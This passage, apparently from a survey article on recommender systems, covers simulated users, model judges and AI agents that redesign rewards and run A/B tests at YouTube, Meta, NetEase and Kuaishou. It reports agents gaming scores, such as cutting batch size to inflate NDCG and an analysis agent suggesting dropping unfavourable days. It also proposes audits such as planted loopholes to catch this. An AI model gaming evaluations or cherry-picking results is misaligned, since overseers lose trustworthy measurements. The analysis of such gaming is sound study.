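The survey covers work that looked for such gaps. Yoon and colleagues compared simulated users with people on five tasks, including choosing which items to talk about, asking for recommendations and giving feedback. They found significant differences, which a better choice of model and prompt could reduce. Zhu and colleagues found that simulated users sometimes give away too much about the target item the recommender is supposed to find, so the recommender scores a success without having inferred the user's taste. Their own simulator is given only the target's attributes, and receives its title only after the recommender has found it.

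### Predicting an A/B test

Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo suggest that running hundreds of simulated users in parallel would give reliable estimates before any live test. Adding simulated users would make the estimates more precise, but it wouldn't correct a bias they all share. Some biases wouldn't change which version wins. If simulated travellers click twice as often as real ones on every version of the hotel agent, the better version still comes out ahead. But if simulated travellers read every word while real ones skim, a version with long descriptions might gain two points in the simulation and lose one with real people.

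Good evidence on how often this happens is hard to find. In their review, Raja and colleagues say that simulators are not yet suitable for high-stakes measurement such as A/B testing or estimating rewards, and recommend them for debugging and exploring what-if questions. Elsewhere in the review, they say two simulators closely predicted A/B results, but the paper they cite for one of them is about a system with a different name, so the claim needs checking.

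Meta's predictor of heart reactions ranked chatbot versions much as live users did, but its task was simpler and it was trained on real reactions.

### Easy approval

A simulator becomes less trustworthy when the recommender learns from it, and less still when each adapts to the other. Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo warn that the two can settle into trivial approval. The recommender suggests something popular, the simulated user accepts it, and both record a success. The recommender then suggests a narrower range of popular items, and the simulated user becomes more likely to accept them. Nothing pushes either to change, and the approval rate looks excellent. Their perspective paper relies on earlier prototypes, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but the mechanism is plausible for models trained to be agreeable.

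An operator can check whether a simulated user approves too readily by planting bad recommendations. If it accepts 95% of the hotels that the real person booked and liked, but also 90% of those the person rejected, its approval barely helps to tell good hotels from bad ones. Freezing the simulator while the recommender trains would stop the two from drifting together. The recommender could still learn the frozen simulator's weaknesses, so the operator would also need some real choices that neither model had seen.

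### An agent that works for the user

A simulated user could also work for the person it imitates. It could reorder a platform's list for a traveller instead of telling the platform what the traveller would probably choose. RAH, the framework in which one agent describes the user and a critic corrects the description, is an early version of this. Its assistant helps a person get suitable recommendations and give feedback on them.

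An assistant that only reorders a site's results can't recommend anything the site left out. Suppose a hotel site returns 50 hotels for each request. On 60% of requests, at least one of them is truly quiet, but a quiet one makes the top five on only 30%. Perfect reordering could raise that 30% to 60% at most, because the site returned no quiet hotels for the other requests. To do better, the assistant would have to search again or try another site.

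It also matters whose feedback trains the assistant. RAH compares its description of a person with that person's own behaviour, which keeps other people's tastes out. But someone who books three hotels a year provides very little evidence, and some of those choices will reflect which hotels the site displayed. The assistant's maker could get more data by training one model on ratings from all its customers. However, the assistant would then again be rewarded for pleasing its users, whoever it is supposed to work for.

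Assistants that send feedback to the platform would also distort its log, as shopping agents' bookings can. The approval loop could then develop in a live market.

### What would justify a larger role

Bing's results support using a language model to label search results and rule out clearly worse rankers, as long as the prompt is chosen using real searchers' labels. Simulated users are useful for finding bugs, such as an agent that stops applying the price limit after three messages. The evidence doesn't yet support using either kind of model to choose between two good versions, or using a guess about satisfaction as a reward.

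A company could test for the shared-model problem by taking two rankers that real searchers prefer equally often, one of them built on the judge's own model, and asking the judge to choose between their results. An unbiased judge would pick each about half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a judge that picks the ranker built on its own model 55% of the time, the company would need about 780 searches, far fewer than Bing's 2.5 million gold pairs.

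Simulators need a track record of predictions that could have been wrong. An operator could have a simulator predict the results of 40 past A/B tests that had clear winners and weren't used to build it. If it got 30 right, its true success rate could plausibly be between 60% and 86%. That might be accurate enough to choose which ideas to test first, but not to skip the live test. The operator should also check that the simulator predicts better than a simple rule, such as always picking the new version, because otherwise the rule would do just as well.

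For everyday labelling, *LLMs as Assessors* describes the aim of using the model where it is confident and people where it isn't. People would still need to check some of the confident labels, because a judge that shares the ranker's mistakes may be confident in them. If the model is confident about 8,000 of 10,000 labels, people could check the other 2,000 and a random 200 of the confident ones. An error rate of 2% among the confident labels would mean about four mistakes in that sample, and a rate of 10% about twenty.

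## Whether agents can be trusted to redesign the reward

The engineering agent that decided to count long hotel visits double was imaginary, but YouTube uses agents that rewrite a recommender's reward in much the same way. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, describe the task as one problem inside another:

θ(Φ) = the weights that minimise the loss L under configuration Φ

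best Φ = the configuration that maximises M(θ(Φ)), provided that G(Φ) ≤ C

The inner problem is ordinary training, which adjusts the model's weights θ to reduce the loss L, a measure of how badly the model predicts the reward. The configuration Φ, which stays fixed during training, includes the reward, the model's architecture and the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights). The outer problem is to find the configuration whose trained model does best on M, the company's north-star metrics in live use, while keeping costs G, such as training, within a limit C.

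At the hotel site, the inner problem would be to train a search agent on a reward that counts long visits double. The outer problem would be to decide whether long visits should count double, which the operator could do by trying other weights and comparing bookings. Wang and colleagues want to choose the reward by its live results, to guard against reward hacking. But the outer search also optimises a proxy, because it maximises what YouTube can measure (M), not value to the user (V).

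### YouTube's two agents

YouTube now divides the outer search, which engineers used to do by hand, between two agents built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The offline agent runs every five minutes to propose changes, start training runs and score the results. It has separate roles for the optimiser, the architecture and the reward, because an agent that had to read all the code began to hallucinate when its prompt reached about 400,000 tokens. Each proposal changes about ten lines of a roughly 1,000-line model definition. Without further instructions, the agent mostly made tiny adjustments, such as trying a learning rate of 0.11 after 0.1, so YouTube now prompts it to balance exploration, exploitation and innovation.

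The online agent runs once a day. It ranks the candidates, trains any that are new to the top group, gives them live traffic and collects the results. It also ends the experiments of candidates that have dropped out of that group. Both agents read a shared journal of every configuration tried, with its offline score and any live results, so the offline agent can avoid the kinds of changes that looked good in training but failed with users. Engineers supply the initial research idea and review the live metrics at the end.

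The online agent's prompt also contains guardrails, such as an instruction not to let a certain metric rise by more than 1%. A language model can misapply an instruction, so a check in ordinary code is safer. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes such a check at the Chinese company NetEase, where agents also propose and test changes to a recommender. Fixed code rejects any change that harms a protected metric too much, even if its overall score is good.

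### Scoring a reward that has just changed

When the agent changes the optimiser or the architecture, it can compare losses because every version still predicts the same reward. It can't do this when it changes the reward. Suppose one reward counts a video as a success if the user shares it, which happens 1% of the time, and another if the user watches most of it, which happens 50% of the time. A model that knows only these averages has a log loss (a common measure of prediction error) of 0.056 on the first reward and 0.69 on the second. The lower loss shows only that rare events are easier to predict on average. An agent judged by loss could even get a perfect score by giving every video the same reward.

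Wang and colleagues therefore score new rewards with measures that don't depend on the reward. Their example is long-watch correlation, or how well the model's predictions match the videos people went on to watch for longer than a set time. A constant reward would fail this test, because a model that gives every video the same score can't pick out the long watches.

This makes the comparison between rewards fair, but it favours rewards that promote long viewing. For someone who wants to reset a router, a video that explains it in 40 seconds may be more useful than one that takes nine minutes. A reward that ranked the short video first could score worse on long-watch correlation and never reach a live test.

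To find new rewards, the agent searches user logs for patterns, such as whether people watch shared videos for longer. From roughly 100 signals, it chose one that indicates whether a user is actively engaging with content, and multiplied the old reward by a factor based on that signal. This might improve the reward by giving less credit to videos that keep playing after the viewer has left the room, but outsiders can't check because the published formula leaves out the quantities. In a separate project, the online agent tuned four numbers in an existing reward. The table shows the live results, with 95% confidence intervals, for YouTube as a whole and for the part of the site where the change was made.

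| Change | YouTube-level metric | Surface-level metric |
|---|---|---|
| New reward | +0.05% (0.02 to 0.08) | +0.17% (0.13 to 0.22) |
| Tuned reward | +0.05% (0.01 to 0.08) | +0.21% (0.13 to 0.29) |

These gains are small but respectable for a mature system. On average, the agents' improvements, including those to the optimiser and architecture, beat 64% of engineers' launches from the previous six months on the YouTube-level metric and 73% on the surface-level one. The tuning took two weeks, after engineers had tried for months without improving both metrics at once.

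However, Wang and colleagues don't name either metric. They describe the ultimate goal as long-term user satisfaction, but they also write that the new rewards target long-term engagement. They tell the reward agent to look for signals that predict engagement. The available signals include both survey answers and watch time, so the metrics could reflect either. If the metrics measure time or visits, the results show that people used YouTube slightly more, which is weaker evidence that the new rewards served them better.

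### An easier test from a smaller batch

Another team at Google gave an agent system a first-stage recommender to improve. *RecEvolve* (Pan, Rungta and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system completed 41 training runs in about two days and raised the model's NDCG, a ranking score that is higher when the right item is nearer the top, by 19.9%, from 0.4796 to 0.5751. More than half of the gain came after the agents gave more weight to training examples with longer watch times. The agents had therefore changed what the model was trained to favor as well as how it was trained.

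In a separate session, the system found a way to raise its score without improving the model. The recommender trains on batches of examples, and for each user it must pick the right item from all those in the batch. The system cut the batch size from about 8,000 to 1,000, which removed seven eighths of the wrong items it could choose. The table shows how much this raises the score for random guessing and for a model that always ranks the right item above 99.5% of the others.

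| | 8,000 candidates | 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess is right | 0.0125% | 0.1% |
| Right item is in a random top 50 | 0.625% | 5% |
| Average position of the right item with the fixed model | 41st | 6th |
| Score for that position, 1 ÷ log₂(position + 1) | 0.19 | 0.36 |

Random guessing becomes eight times as successful, and the unchanged model's score nearly doubles. People noticed the exploit and reversed the change. As with Cursor's broken tool calls, the fault was in how the system calculated the score. Batch size is a legitimate training setting, but here it also determined how hard the test was. The engineers could prevent this exploit by always testing against the same number of candidates, in code that the agents can't edit. NetEase keeps its training and evaluation pipeline fixed for a similar reason.

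The agents also adapted to the length of the test. When Pan and colleagues allowed fewer training steps, the agents favoured very high learning rates that improved the score quickly. The researchers sensibly checked short runs against full-length ones.

They then tested the best model on live users and report that user satisfaction rose by 3.77%. They don't define satisfaction, so it's unclear whether people were happier with what they saw. The measure could come from a survey, ratings or a formula based on viewing, and they describe the table containing it as a summary of engagement and content metrics. They also give no margin of error, test length or number of users. If the measure includes watch time, part of the rise may reflect the extra weight that the agents gave to watch time in training.

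### Meta's agent for a live recommender

The agent in *CORAL* has a narrower job. Meta's engineers choose engagement as the goal and fix the budget, and the agent divides that budget among parts of a live recommender. In one video service, it set how many candidates each source could contribute. Some sources relied on a user's history and others on the content or the current context.

Every three days, the agent reviews each source's performance, along with its decisions and their results from the last three cycles, and proposes new shares. If they exceed the budget, ordinary code replaces them with the closest allocation that fits. For example, if the agent proposed 60, 40 and 12 candidates with a limit of 100, the code might return 56, 36 and 8. The system then applies the new shares and adds their measured effect to the agent's memory for the next cycle.

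Meta ran A/B tests on three rounds of the agent's proposals. The first proposal slightly increased watch time but not viewing sessions. In the second round, the agent shifted the budget too aggressively, and the gain disappeared. After several more cycles, it reached an allocation that raised sessions by 0.16% and watch time by 0.15% at no extra serving cost. A later version with separate allocations for different groups raised sessions by 0.23% among new users with little history. The recovery after the second round suggests that the agent can learn from a failed change, but with only one sequence of three rounds, it could also be luck.

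In another service, the agent chose how much computing to use for each group of users. It saved millions of dollars a year in its first round and increased the savings by 44% in the second, while engagement was "statistically unchanged". This means the test didn't detect a loss, but without a confidence interval we can't tell how large a loss it could have missed.

When no A/B result is available, the agent compares the three days before a change with the three days after it. If it changed something on a Thursday, it would compare Monday through Wednesday with Thursday through Saturday, and might mistake a weekend effect for an effect of the change. Its mistakes are limited because it can't change the goal or exceed the budget. An agent that can rewrite the reward can do more good, but its mistakes can spread to every model that later trains on that reward.

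### What a live test catches

Live tests are a good defence against tricks like the smaller batch, because changing a training setting doesn't make viewers' choices easier to predict. They also filter out many changes that only looked good offline. *AgentX* (2026) describes agents at Kuaishou that develop and test changes to its recommenders. In one study of new model designs, 104 of 180 completed runs beat a simplified version of the company's model on public data. Kuaishou tested 22 of these on users, but only five did better and two were fit to launch.

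Live test results can also help an agent repair a bad idea. Another set of Kuaishou's agents changed a ranking formula to favour videos that people shared, saved or replayed. The first version brought only weak gains, and the agents concluded that the signal was too noisy because bait can also attract shares. They added a quality condition, and the second version raised watch time by 0.071%.

*AgentX* goes too far when it treats A/B results as the authoritative reward for its agents and describes them as the signal closest to real value. A bug that worsened Bing's results raised searches and revenue, so an agent that relied on those live counts would have kept it. Kuaishou also monitors guardrail metrics, but a change that moderately harms one can still launch after a review if its gain is large enough. In those cases, how well users are protected depends on how well the reviewers weigh the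 harm against the gain.

Longer tests would catch some changes that annoy people gradually. *JourneyFormer* (2026) reports that Airbnb usually tests ranking models for three weeks. CORAL's cycle lasts three days, and Wang and colleagues don't say how long YouTube's tests run. But even a three-week test may end before a guest's stay, and a longer test also gives a system more time to benefit from changing its users.

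Searching more widely makes the gap between M and V matter more. Suppose a change's effect on a live metric is the sum of two independent parts, a real benefit to users and extra activity that doesn't benefit them. Suppose also that both parts follow bell curves with an average of zero and the same spread. If the operator picks the change with the largest measured gain, on average only half of that gain is real benefit. Testing 100 changes instead of 10 tends to find a change that benefits users more, but the extra activity grows by the same amount on average. Adding users to each test wouldn't reduce this error, because it doesn't come from sampling noise. The outcome would be worse if a few changes could raise the metric greatly while harming the service, since a wider search is more likely to find them.

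### More experiments, more false winners

Running more experiments also produces more false positives from random noise. YouTube's engineers ran one to ten experiments a week by hand, and its agents run about 100. At the usual 5% significance level, a change with no effect has a 2.5% chance of looking like a significant improvement. In a three-week deployment, Kuaishou's agents turned 374 ideas into 100 live tests and ten launchable changes. If 90 of the 100 changes had no effect, we would expect about two false positives at that level. Kuaishou also requires a minimum effect size, which should remove some of them.

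If agents' ideas were as good as engineers', running ten times as many experiments would produce ten times as many false winners and ten times as many real ones. The share of winners that are false rises only if the ideas get worse. Kuaishou's agents do seem to have worse ideas on average, since 2.7% of their ideas led to a launch, compared with 5.1% of engineers' ideas. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (Schultzberg, 2026) cites an analysis of nearly 5,000 effects from online experiments, which estimated that about 70% of the effects were zero. The table below starts from that figure and assumes that agents' changes help half as often as engineers' changes, that no changes do harm, and that a test detects half of the helpful ones.

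| Per week | Engineers | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 10 | 100 |
| Helpful changes | 3 | 15 |
| Helpful changes detected | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Changes with no effect | 7 | 85 |
| False winners | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| Share of winners that are false | 10% | 22% |

The agents still find five times as many real improvements, so the operator may reasonably prefer them. But the operator would also launch about two useless changes a week, up from one every five or six weeks.

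Agents can make this worse by building on changes that only appeared to help. At NetEase, a change that scored well enough in one offline run became the baseline for later changes. Suppose every version has a true score of 0.700, and single runs vary by a thousandth or two. A lucky run at 0.7012 becomes the baseline, then a luckier one at 0.7023 replaces it. The recorded scores rise although the model hasn't improved. Zhang and colleagues call this the "KEEP ratchet". Their system completed 1,586 offline evaluations and adopted about 70 changes, each after one run, with its optional correction for noise switched off. Engineers still decided which changes to test live and which to launch.

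An agent that helps analyse experiments can also search for a flattering result. Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues (2026) found in *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* that Meta's analysis agent sometimes recommended dropping days with unfavourable results. Some employees asked it to find any seven-day period in which their change looked significant. The agent can run in seconds a search that might take a person hours. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) calculates that a change with no effect has a 64% chance of producing at least one significant result across 20 independent comparisons. Meta now audits the agent's sessions for such searches, and Daley and colleagues argue that launch decisions should rest on metrics and a test length fixed in advance.

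Some researchers think companies worry too much about launching changes that only appear to work. *A Decision Theoretic Approach to A/B Testing* (Goldberg and Johndrow, 2017) argues that the 5% significance level may be too strict in some settings. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) goes further and derives a rule that a company whose changes have no effect on average should launch any change with a positive estimated effect. The reasoning is that a useless change does no harm, while waiting for strong evidence means losing many small improvements.

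This is a good argument for changes such as a faster optimiser, provided they add little complexity. It's weaker for changes to the reward. A new reward can have no effect on the north-star metric and still change which videos people see, or which creators get an audience. Later models will also learn from the new reward, so the operator should want stronger evidence before adopting it.

A stricter threshold is one way to get that evidence. If YouTube divided the 5% significance level by 100 to allow for a week's experiments (the Bonferroni correction that Schultzberg defends), a gain would have to be about 3.5 standard errors above zero to pass. Judging by the rounded intervals, the surface-level gain is about seven standard errors above zero for the new reward and five for the tuned one, so both would pass easily. The YouTube-level gains are both around three and might not pass. This matters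 most for the tuned reward, because the agent chose it using live results alone. Wang and colleagues don't report how many versions the agent tried, or whether they retested the chosen version on new users.

A fixed correction is hard to set when nobody knows how many experiments the agents will run. *Always-On Experimentation* (2026) offers a method that limits the expected share of false discoveries as new changes keep arriving. A simpler option is to test every winner again on new users. In the example above, this would cut the agents' false winners from about two a week to one every 19 weeks. It would add only about ten tests a week, but these would reject half of the real improvements unless they included more users.

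### An audit of the agents

An operator could start with 100 experiments in which both groups of users get the same recommender, without telling the agents. The agents should report about two or three winners by chance. Eight or more would suggest that they were choosing favourable days or metrics. The operator could also plant a known loophole in a copy of the offline test, such as an adjustable number of candidates, and see whether the agents exploit it and whether anyone notices.

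These checks would show whether the agents measure honestly, but not whether their rewards serve users. To test that, the operator could randomly assign users to three versions of the recommender for a year: one with the original reward, one with rewards redesigned by engineers, and one with rewards redesigned by agents. The versions would have to train on separate data, and both redesign teams would have the same north-star metrics and the same rules for launching a change. Engineers can also chase a bad metric, so comparing the agents only with the original reward would not show whether the agents are worse than the engineers they replace.

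The operator would first compare each group's total gain with the sum of the gains claimed at each launch. If the agents had claimed twenty gains of 0.05%, their group should be about 1% ahead of the group with the original reward. A much smaller lead would suggest that many of the claimed gains were false or had faded, although some changes might have cancelled each other out.

The operator would then ask a random sample of each group whether they were glad of what they had watched the month before, and keep the answers out of the agents' journal so that the agents couldn't optimise for them. If 60% said yes in one group, the operator would need about 38,000 answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one percentage point. If the agents beat the engineers on the north-star metrics but not on the survey, the operator could still let them tune optimisers and budgets,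 but people should decide what counts towards the reward.
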